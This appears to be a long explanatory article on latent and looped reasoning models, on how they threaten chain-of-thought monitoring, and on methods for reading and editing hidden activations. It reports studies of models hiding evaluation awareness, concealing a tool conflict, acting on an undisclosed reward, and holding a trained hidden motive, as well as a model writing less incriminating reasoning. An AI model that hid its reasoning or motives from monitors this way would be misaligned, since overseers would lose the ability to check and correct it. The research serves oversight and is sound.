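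An edit would still have some effect in a model with shared storage, since the network recomputes everything after the altered token. But the model could keep building on results from before the edit through the stored vectors. Replacing every later line that mentions the old conclusion might therefore not remove that conclusion from the model's reasoning.

Long-term memory could extend the same problem beyond a single run. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that if a system stores hidden vectors, then reads them in a later session, processes them further and stores them again, neither the model's size nor the length of the text limits the system's opaque serial depth. Editing the current chain of thought would not change the stored vectors.

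### What is known about Astra

These designs attracted wide attention on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, when the technology publication The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth. It discussed the security concerns the next day in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026). According to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that, if true, the news might be the worst single development for AI safety so far.

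Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra uses loops, and he promised to give more details of the architecture later. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. When Hashim's publication asked for more information, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's post.

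Raschka thinks Astra is highly likely to use some form of looping but regards this as unconfirmed, because Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers. The statement would also fit a model that loops a small section several times. For example, running 16 of 64 layers four times, as in the table above, increases the depth by only 75%.

The statement leaves out much of what an outsider would need to calculate the opaque serial depth. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't convert a multiple of it into a number. Pachocki did not say how many loops Astra runs, which layers they cover, or whether it was trained to run more loops than OpenAI now allows. He also did not say whether "depth" refers to one token or a whole run, or how the loops store their keys and values. If they share storage, a figure for one token would be of little use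 in estimating the total.

The comparison with GPT-4 may also understate how much deeper Astra is than more recent models. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. Astra could then be two or three times as deep as its predecessors and still fit Pachocki's description.

Astra's behaviour doesn't settle the question. In the model's system card, OpenAI reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write incriminating information there. Greater depth might have contributed to these differences and to Astra's unusually high scores on silent reasoning, but so might the more general improvements in training that OpenAI has linked to silent reasoning. Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

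A looped reasoning model writes tokens throughout its chain of thought, and the loops take place between them. Some of the coverage overstated what looping does. Kahn writes that the final answer is a looped model's only output in natural language, but that description fits Coconut much better.

### Whether more loops pay

One response to the reports is that a looped model is no worse than an ordinary model of the same depth. Replacing 120 distinct layers with two passes through 60 leaves the opaque serial depth about the same and gives an editor the same opportunities to intervene. Sharing weights also restricts what the second half of the calculation can do, which might make it slightly easier to study. On this view, people should judge Astra by its depth and by behavioural tests, and the repetition of some layers matters little.

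Critics worry more about the next model. A developer has to train a deeper ordinary transformer, whereas a looped model may be able to run extra loops with little or no further training. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. The policy institute IAPS describes the incentive in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Every developer might benefit if all of them kept readable reasoning, but each could fear losing to a competitor that gave it up to lower costs.

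The strength of this pressure depends on whether extra loops improve results enough to justify the added computation. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50–90% less computing power. Looping alone doesn't explain savings that large because, as Raschka points out, running 22 blocks twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different blocks once. Looping mainly saves the memory needed for the weights. A looped model saves computation only if it matches a larger model with fewer block applications, or if easy tokens leave the loop early.

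Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop improved the model too little to justify the extra computation, and that more loops made training slower and less stable. Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 design that lets each token take a different number of loops, did worse than an ordinary transformer at the smallest model size tested. At larger sizes it caught up and often did better on small training budgets, but the differences nearly disappeared on the largest budget. Huginn shows that a model can run dozens of loops, but not that this is the best use of a large compute budget.

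These results make a rapid move to hundreds of loops per token look unlikely. However, they come from models far smaller than Astra, and the best number of loops could change with scale. The critics are right that developers can increase the number of loops, but there is little evidence so far that a large increase would help much.

The incentive to adopt hidden feedback between tokens may be stronger. Wang and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. Their full-bandwidth versions matched or came close to standard models trained on roughly 1.5 times as much text, and the feedback added less than 1% to the computation for each generated token. Extra training passes offset some of that gain, since the schedule described above raised the average from 1 pass per batch to about 1.28. The models also often wrote shorter chains of thought, as one would expect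 if some intermediate results had moved into vectors. If these gains persist in large models, a company could greatly increase opaque serial depth without running any layer twice per token.

### Asking companies to disclose depth

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long serial tasks, other things being equal, until interpretability methods offer comparable insight. The brief sets no numerical threshold for when a design stops meeting this advice.

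In its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks companies to publish the approximate range of opaque serial depths across their most capable general-purpose models. The range would cover internal prototypes as well as released products, if they are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. A company could keep its exact design secret by giving each depth as a multiple of an open model's, calculated in the same way. Pachocki's comparison has this form but uses a closed model as the reference.

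Outside evaluators would verify the figures. Interviews with employees and a way for staff to report false claims might be enough for this, so the evaluators wouldn't necessarily need to see the architecture. Redwood also wants companies to let outsiders examine their evidence on monitorability, perhaps every six months, and to publish a policy on how they weigh performance against readable reasoning when they choose an architecture.

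Depth is useful because a company can calculate it before spending money on training, and because it would immediately reveal a move to designs such as Coconut. It is a weaker guide to smaller changes, and it misses some hidden communication. For example, two AI agents could share a great deal without text by exchanging parts of their stored keys and values, which would add little to the depth. Redwood therefore also asks companies to describe how their agents communicate.

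A separate proposal, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, focuses on written reasoning. It calls for outside access to chains of thought and for companies to disclose four indicators: how natural the text is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the chain of thought helps them. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none discloses all four.

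## Can the thoughts of a latent reasoning model be edited?

Suppose a café has 4 tables with 3 chairs each and buys 5 more chairs. A model that reasons in text might count the chairs by writing "4 × 3 = 12. 12 + 5 = 17." If someone changes the 12 to 13 and the model follows the edit, the answer becomes 18. A Coconut model can do the same calculation with a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers in place of the written middle step. None of those numbers has to be 12. To make the same edit, someone would have to find out which vector carries the result, how it encodes 12, and how to change it to encode 13.

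### Finding a number in a vector

The simplest way to read such a vector is the logit lens, which puts it through the model's output layer as if the model were about to write a token. If "12" gets the highest score, the vector probably contains 12 in some form. Probes can also detect properties that no single token expresses, but researchers have to train them on examples labeled for that property.

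Both tools only read vectors, so researchers use activation patching to find out what a vector does. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the method with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces one hidden state with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", replacing that hidden state was enough to change the answer. If it still answers "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere.

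The same method works on latent steps. Swapping in a thought vector from a problem whose middle result is 13 should change the café's 17 to 18, and the editor doesn't need to know how the vector encodes 13. Finding the right place to make the swap still takes trial and error. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes patching a three-layer model one layer and one position at a time, which takes 4 × (n + 9) runs for each altered problem with n inputs, or 56 runs for five inputs.

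### An edit that partly works

The clearest success comes from Llama 3.2 1B, a small model trained with CODI, which teaches a model to solve problems both in writing and in latent vectors. Training makes the hidden state just before the answer in latent mode more similar to the corresponding state in written mode. Researchers gave the model six latent steps and tested it on 1,000 arithmetic problems made from 20 templates.

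In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and then each member recruits 2 more people. The solution is 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed 8 in the third latent vector and 16 in the fifth. Across the test problems, it usually decoded the correct intermediate values at these two positions, even when the model's final answer was wrong.

The researchers then overwrote the vector at each position with an average vector from other problems. At the third and fifth positions, accuracy stayed the same if the other problems had the same intermediate value and fell noticeably if they had a different one. Neither replacement made any difference at the remaining positions. This is good evidence that the third and fifth vectors carry the intermediate values and that the model uses them.

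They also tested whether an edit could produce a particular wrong answer. For example, if the fifth vector encodes 20 instead of 16, the model should answer 8 + 20 = 28. Such answers were much more common than with no patch or a random vector, so the edit did more than disrupt the calculation. But they were not very frequent, because the prompt still pointed to the original answer.

To see how much the prompt contributed, the researchers replaced the hidden states of its numbers with averages over 50 versions of each template. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% with nothing altered. Vectors from other problems with the same intermediate values worked just as well, while vectors with different values did not raise accuracy at all. A latent edit therefore has the same weakness as a text edit,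 since the model can also work out the answer directly from the question.

The model reached most of its accuracy without latent steps. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the same model scored 36.7% when it answered directly, 41.6% with latent steps and 42.1% with written ones. On an easier arithmetic set, latent steps raised the score from 67.8% to 83.3%. On commonsense questions, they did not improve the score.

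### Recovering a whole calculation

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) looked for complete solutions in latent vectors. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters). For each arithmetic problem, they worked backwards from the answer through a known correct solution, checking whether every number it needed was among the ten most likely tokens at an earlier latent step.

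When the models answered correctly, this search found a full solution in 65–93% of cases if it could also use numbers from the question. Without those numbers, the rate fell from 93% to 65% for Coconut on GPT-2 and to 8–17% for the other three models, because their vectors mostly held results and not the numbers used to calculate them. The search found solutions to unrelated problems only 2–8% of the time, so the ten-token lists were too short to contain most calculations by chance.

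A second method, which needs no known solution, is to guess which step a vector encodes, change a number in the question, and check whether the decoded result changes accordingly. If the question is changed so that the café has 4 chairs at each table, the decoded 12 should become 16. For Coconut on GPT-2, at least one of three such checks succeeded for every step in 93% of correctly answered problems, and all three succeeded in 67%.

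These checks show that the vector depends on the question. Dilgren and Wiegreffe changed the prompts but did not edit the vectors, so the checks do not show whether the vector affects the answer. The researchers do not claim that the models use the decoded calculations.

On logic problems, the models hardly needed latent steps. These problems give statements such as "every A is a B" and ask which category something belongs to. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the latent reasoning short and made the models answer, the answers were almost always the same, even with no latent steps. Models that reasoned in text, by contrast, needed 47–98% of their written reasoning to settle on an answer.

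Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could answer with written steps, latent steps or no steps. In arithmetic, compared with answering directly, latent steps raised accuracy by 5.9 percentage points in the best of four models and lowered it by 2.4 in the worst. Much of the benefit of latent training may therefore come from practising on worked solutions, and the vectors may contribute little when the model answers.

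### Why a readable number may not be the one in use

Suppose a thought vector has only two entries, (12, 12). The logit lens reads the first entry, and the model's next calculation uses the second. Changing the first to 13 makes the vector decode to "13", but the answer stays at 17. Changing the second to 13 instead makes the answer 18, although the vector still decodes to "12". In a real network, the copy the model uses could also be in the hidden states of the prompt, and the thought vector could be a by-product.

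In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested whether readable patterns are evidence of latent reasoning by looking for them in models that lacked the supposed mechanism. One control, built on GPT-2 like the other models, replaced the vectors that Coconut feeds back with fixed learned tokens, so it couldn't pass a result from its last layer to its first through those positions. Yet its hidden states at those positions decoded to correct intermediate numbers more often than CODI's did.

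The control may really use the numbers found in it, since the fixed tokens could work like filler. But finding the numbers evidently doesn't show that a model works through them one latent step at a time. Aswal and colleagues found the same problem with the well-known claim that Coconut's vectors explore several paths through a logic problem at once, because the control showed that pattern too.

They then removed the latent positions altogether. As another control, they used a Coconut model whose training sometimes jumped to other stages of the curriculum, which gradually replaces written steps with latent ones.

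| Model | Logic, intact | Logic, thoughts removed | Arithmetic, intact | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Fixed thought tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

Coconut clearly relied on its latent steps for arithmetic and hardly at all for logic. The mixed-stage model did better at arithmetic without them, perhaps because its training had included written steps and it went back to writing them.

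Removal is a crude test, because a model may have a backup route that it uses only when the vectors are missing. Aswal and colleagues therefore also patched vectors. They ran the model on a second problem with a different answer, pasted in hidden states from the first, and measured how far the output moved back towards the first answer:

recovery = 1 − (distance from the original output after the patch) / (distance without the patch).

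The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the output is at a distance of 4 with the second problem and the patch reduces this to 1, the recovery is 0.75. In arithmetic, patching all the latent positions together gave the best recovery for both Coconut and CODI, better than patching the prompt. Patching single positions had small effects. In logic, patching the latent positions recovered nothing.

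Editing a latent vector may change a model's answer even if the vector contributed almost nothing to the original answer. In the last experiment, Aswal and colleagues found the directions at each latent step in which a small change would most affect the model's error, then magnified the vector's component in those directions by up to 100 times. In Coconut, this changed many answers to logic problems, far more than magnifying random directions did, even though the model could solve the problems without any latent steps.

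### Larger models mostly ignore the change

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, compared latent and written reasoning in four Coconut-trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they shifted hidden states so that a probe would classify a harmful request as safe, and checked whether the model's response changed to match. With LLaMA 3 8B, this worked in 50% of cases when they altered the states of written reasoning and in 5% when they altered latent steps. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the rates were about 12% and 10%. In a second test, they tried to give the model a different personality, and altering written reasoning was much more effective in all four models.

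Zhang and colleagues also swapped reasoning between unrelated MMLU questions. With written reasoning, LLaMA 3 8B's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4%. With latent reasoning, it stayed at about 61%, although 17.9% of the individual answers changed. They conclude that the latent vectors are placeholders and contain no faithful reasoning. That is fair for these tasks, but neither the training nor the test required the models to rely much on their vectors. The models were first trained on PrOntoQA, one of the logic datasets on which Dilgren and Wiegreffe found latent steps unnecessary, and MMLU mostly tests recall.

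Latent steps have a better chance of affecting the answer in arithmetic. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trained Coconut and CODI versions of three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested them mainly on mathematics. Removing all latent vectors changed only 10.7% of answers. Transplanting a full set of vectors from another problem changed 2.5%, while transplanting written reasoning changed 95%.

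The latent transplant moved the output towards the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, against 30.0% for text. Chang and colleagues describe this as a successful transfer of a reasoning plan, but random shifts would score about 50% if they were equally likely to go towards the other answer or away from it. The transplant also left 97.5% of answers unchanged, which makes it of little use to an editor.

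Smaller, targeted edits did more. The most effective one moved an early thought vector z a short way in the direction that made the correct answer likelier:

z′ = z − η‖z‖ ∇L / ‖∇L‖.

L measures how improbable the model finds the target answer, ∇L is the direction in which L rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. This edit changed 24.1% of answers and raised the target answer's log-probability by 1.02 on average, which multiplies its probability by about 2.8. Turning the vector towards one taken from a suitable example changed 21.5% of answers. These vectors can therefore affect the answer. However, the first method starts from the answer the editor wants and calculates a change that should make it more likely. The editor never has to identify a belief or an intermediate step, and the resulting vector may not represent one.

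The clearest case of latent vectors whose content doesn't matter comes from a larger model, Qwen3-14B. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained it to choose chess moves after four latent steps, then used reinforcement learning to reward legal and strong moves. Before and after the reinforcement learning, Kshirsagar replaced the latent vectors in several ways and counted how many of the model's moves were legal across 100 positions.

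| Content of the latent positions | Legal moves before reinforcement learning | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% |
| The same average thought for every board | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of matching size | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44% | 57% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

An average thought contains no information about the current board, yet it worked as well as the real ones. Replacing the thoughts with zeros made performance collapse because the network had never received an input of all zeros. If Kshirsagar had tried only that replacement, the thoughts would have wrongly looked essential. A convincing causal test therefore needs a replacement that the model can process normally, and ideally a prediction of the specific wrong answer that should result.

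In chess, the model chose the best move only 9–10% of the time, about as often as someone picking legal moves at random, so there may have been little board-specific reasoning to disturb.

### Reading and editing between loops

In a looped transformer, the natural place to look for intermediate steps is the hidden state after each loop. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined these states in Huginn, whose looped middle section has four blocks. Huginn was given sums such as 2 × 3 + 1 and made to answer directly. If it worked step by step, 6 should become prominent before 7. On 67 correctly answered sums, the intermediate result and the final answer both rose quickly in the first few loops, and the final answer generally ranked higher from the start.

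The decoded output also depended on the decoding method. With the logit lens, the fourth block's output decoded to words such as "friendships" and "unity". When Lu and colleagues first passed the same vector through Huginn's closing layers, it decoded to digits. The pattern reversed for the first block, where the logit lens gave digits and the closing layers gave general words such as "answer". A monitor using the wrong method could therefore mistake an ordinary calculation for noise.

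Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, decoded hidden states using a lens that accounts for later processing. They estimated how a small change in an early hidden state affects a later one, averaged this over 1,000 texts, and used the result to translate the early state before applying the output layer. They gave Ouro a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". The states decoded to footwear in the first loop and to Italy, a word not in the prompt, by the second.

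Wang and Reid also edited the states, and the two models responded differently. Each of Ouro's loops ends in a state that decodes to a token, and the next loop recomputes concepts such as Italy from that state, so it tends to undo an edit made in the previous loop. Wang and Reid had to repeat an edit in every remaining loop to make it last.

Huginn has no such checkpoints, and a concept stays readable in its state through all 16 loops tested. But Huginn receives the encoded input again at every loop and recomputes the concept from it, so edits to the state wear off after about two loops. Editing the question was the most reliable way to edit Huginn's hidden reasoning. When Wang and Reid swapped the encoded question for one that differed by a word, the model gave the new question's answer in all 30 tests, even when they made the swap at the twelfth loop.

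A readable state also didn't guarantee that the model could report what someone had put there. Only Ouro could name concepts that Wang and Reid had injected. Huginn put concepts it had computed itself into words 98% of the time, but it never named an injected one in 97 attempts.

Some readings of hidden states don't show what to edit. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict from Ouro's hidden states whether its answer would be correct. Probes trained on the second or third loop worked on the fourth without measurable loss. Such a probe might warn that an answer is going wrong, but it wouldn't show which step was wrong.

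### Turning a translation back into a vector

Suppose a monitoring program decodes the café model's thought vector and records "12" in a log. Changing the log to "13" doesn't affect the model's reasoning, because the model continues from the vector and never reads the log.

For the edit to affect the model's answer, the editor has to convert "13" back into a vector. One option is to collect thought vectors from many problems, subtract the average of those that encode 12 from the average of those that encode 13, and add the result to the original vector. This keeps the vector's other information. Building a new vector from "13" alone would discard that information, because a single decoded word captures only a small part of a thought vector. As a control, the editor can first convert the unedited translation back into a vector. If the answer changes, the translation has lost information needed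 to produce it.

Google DeepMind ran a large-scale version of that control on DiffusionGemma, a 26-billion-parameter model. DiffusionGemma drafts a block of tokens at once and revises it in up to 48 steps. Between steps, it passes on the draft and a vector for each position. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examined whether those vectors hide reasoning.

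Each vector is a weighted average of token vectors,

s = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … ,

where pᵢ is the probability the model currently gives to token i and eᵢ is that token's usual input vector. Engels and colleagues kept the probabilities of only the eight likeliest tokens, or only of tokens above 3%, and spread the rest evenly over the vocabulary. They rebuilt the vectors from these shortened lists and let the model continue. Its scores in programming, mathematics and science didn't fall.

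With the 3% cut-off, more than 85% of the remaining tokens were recognisable even at the first steps. Most of these were guesses for words that ended up at or near the same position, or for words with similar meanings. If the states between steps count as readable, DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth drops from 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model to 1.1 times. The 28.6 figure assumes the model runs all 48 steps, but it usually stops after 12 to 16.

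An editor could in principle move probability from "12" to "13" and rebuild the vector with the model's own formula. Engels and colleagues shortened the lists but did not plant false values in them, so it is still unknown whether such an edit would survive the following steps. The model might undo it, because it can revise any token in the draft and still consult the prompt.

One of their examples shows why an editor would want to reach these intermediate drafts. They asked DiffusionGemma for a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the later terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold". The finished text therefore contains no 3 to change, even though the later terms depended on it.

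*J-CoT* (2026) builds the conversion into the design of a latent reasoning model. The model carries a set of weights attached to vocabulary items from each cycle and reads them in at the start of the next, so changing these weights changes what the model uses. Within each cycle, the model still calculates in ordinary hidden states, and training could give a weight labelled "Italy" a purpose unrelated to Italy.

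### From school arithmetic to general reasoning

The successful experiments had unusually favourable conditions. The intermediate results were small whole numbers, each with its own token, and the CODI templates always had exactly two. Both training methods also used written solutions, which probably encouraged the vectors to follow the same steps. A model that learned latent reasoning through reinforcement learning alone, without written solutions to imitate, might develop vectors that don't correspond to any words.

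Model size also matters, but its effect depends on the training method. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe moved from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model, the share of calculations they could verify changed by at most 8 percentage points with CODI and fell by as much as 49 with Coconut. In the experiments on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the usual obstacle was that the vectors barely affected the answer. One likely reason is that larger models can solve more of these problems while reading the prompt. Removing the latent steps lowered the arithmetic accuracy of GPT-2 with Coconut by 28 percentage points, but changed about a tenth of the answers in Chang and colleagues' larger models.

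None of these experiments covers the case that would worry people most, a large general model that can't reach its answer without a long series of latent steps. The answer would have to depend on the model's latent vectors, so an edit in the right place should have more effect than it did in chess or on MMLU. But finding that place would be much harder, because a model with 60 layers and 1,000 latent steps has 60,000 combinations of layer and step to patch. A belief such as "the user is lying" also has no single token to look for and no neighbouring value to swap in.

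DiffusionGemma is the best evidence that a large general model can pass readable states from step to step. Its vectors are readable largely because the model builds them from token vectors, which Coconut does not do. Engels and colleagues warn that a different architecture, or a large amount of reinforcement learning that rewards only final results, could make such states much harder to read.

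## Can beliefs be read and changed in a model's activations instead?

Ordinary language models reason in text, but their hidden states also hold intermediate results and beliefs that they never write out. In 2026, Anthropic published two ways to turn hidden states into words. Natural language autoencoders produce several sentences about a hidden state, and the J-lens produces a ranked list of single tokens. Researchers have also edited such readings and written them back into the model, so they can try to change a belief that isn't in the chain of thought.

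### Describing a hidden state in sentences

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives a hidden state and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained such pairs for three Claude models in three steps:

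1. Claude Opus 4.5 read many snippets of text and described what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each.
2. The verbaliser learned to produce these descriptions from the matching hidden states, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse.
3. The verbaliser wrote new descriptions, and reinforcement learning rewarded it when the reconstructor's vector ĥ came close to the original h. The reconstructor kept learning from the same descriptions.

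They scored each pair by the share of variance it recovered,

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average hidden state. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The pairs scored about 0.3–0.4 after the second step and 0.6–0.8 at the end.

In one of their cases, the descriptions added evidence that was missing from the transcript. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool. The researchers also used a separate method to trace how internal features influenced the output. The results supported this explanation and showed that the model's earlier result had more influence than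 the tool's. The false 492 was in effect a text edit, and it didn't override the answer the model already held in its hidden states.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for unspoken suspicion that a task was a test. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if at least one description referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this happened on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and in under 1% of ordinary Claude.ai conversations. In a test of destructive actions during coding, the rate was 16%, although the model never voiced any suspicion.

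Nobody can observe the model's true belief to check these figures, so the researchers tested whether the measure moved in the expected direction. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations. Steering the hidden states towards "this is a test" raised it, and steering them away lowered it. The measure can still miss a lot of awareness. In a blackmail scenario, it detected awareness less often than awareness appeared in the written reasoning, apparently because it sampled only 50 tokens of a response several thousand tokens long.

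The descriptions also helped audit a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. An AI auditor with the descriptions but no access to the training data identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts. Without the descriptions, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

### How far to trust the descriptions

Anthropic released autoencoders for four open models, and their descriptions of activations contain many invented details. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the text the model had read contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the descriptions' claims. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description contained three other names. The descriptions were still informative, since a second model that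 saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97–99% of the time.

That error rate can overstate the problem for someone looking for hidden reasoning. If a model is planning to end a line with "rabbit" and the text hasn't mentioned a rabbit yet, a correct description of the plan would count as unsupported. This doesn't explain invented names, though, and nobody has a comparable error rate for claims about the model's reasoning.

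More training may not reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued, while Lek and colleagues found that it rose as reconstruction improved in their own training runs on three open models. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the method rewards descriptions that identify a hidden state, whether or not they describe it correctly. For example, if the text is about Korea's Joseon dynasty, the description might name a Joseon king whom the text never mentions. The name still points the reconstructor to the right dynasty, so the false claim can improve the score.

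For this reason, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately instead of accepting a whole description because it reconstructs well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this by deleting one claim at a time. Deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. Claims were more reliable when they described broad themes rather than details, or when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. The pairs didn't seem to be using a secret code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced their scores only slightly.

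Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims in descriptions of hidden states by adding a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims. Rewarding truth throughout training made the descriptions vague. They also tested whether descriptions reveal why a model gave an answer. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. If it answered the last question incorrectly, they removed the square to see whether the answer changed. Another model used a description of the hidden state at the square to predict whether the answer would change.

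Changes to the autoencoder that improved most other results didn't improve these predictions. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that hidden states contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. They cite an earlier study in which several methods for reading activations, including autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing the prompt would change a model's behaviour. A description may therefore show that the model noticed a hint but not whether the hint decided the answer.

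### Reading single words with the J-lens

The lens that Wang and Reid used to read looped models is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, where they applied it to ordinary Claude models. For each layer, the averaged effects of small changes on the final layer, at the same position and later ones, form a matrix J. To read a hidden state h, they compute

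softmax(W · norm(J h)),

where W is the model's output matrix and norm is its usual rescaling step. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because of the averaging, a high score means that the hidden state generally makes the model more likely to say the word at some point, even if it isn't about to say it now.

The readings can show the intermediate steps of a calculation that the model doesn't write out. When Claude Opus 4.5 answered "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", it wrote only 49, but 21 reached the top of the list first, followed by 42 several layers later and 49 only in the last layers.

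The J-lens needs one matrix multiplication per layer, whereas an autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every hidden state and becomes impractical on transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. But the J-lens produces only a list of words. The list might contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related, and it may omit a concept that has no single-token name. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Some readings from later layers also make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues have not measured how often this happens, so the overall error rate is unknown.

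### Writing an edited reading back

Each token has its own direction in the hidden states, which makes it possible to exchange one concept for another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in the readings, though neither the prompt nor the answer contains it. Gurnee and colleagues split the hidden state into an amount a of the "spider" direction, an amount b of the "ant" direction, and a remainder r. They then swapped the two amounts:

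a·spider + b·ant + r → b·spider + a·ant + r.

Making this swap at every token position changed the model's top answer to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, with the replacement chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the answer that matched the replacement 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to check whether the first swap had worked only because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8". Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had worked out "8".

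One swap could also affect several kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded 76 times at normal strength and 101 times at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that had barely appeared in the readings before the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, so an editor trying to change Tesla's unwritten age at death from 86 to 79 might well fail.

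Autoencoders allow more elaborate edits. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote it to be about a mouse, with matching changes such as "cheese" for "carrots". They had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors and added the difference, Δ, to the original hidden state:

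h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the push. This worked about half the time, for instance producing "a ferocious mouse". Some other completions were garbled. Replacing the whole hidden state with the vector rebuilt from the edited description did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, perhaps because the rebuilt vector had lost too much. In Claude 3.5 Haiku it did work, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

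The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit might only have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this objection. The researchers told Opus 4.6 in the system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description at a single token of the system prompt, and the resulting vector made odd answers more common than a random vector did. This edit changed how the model treated the incentive without specifying which number to choose. However, the model's original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

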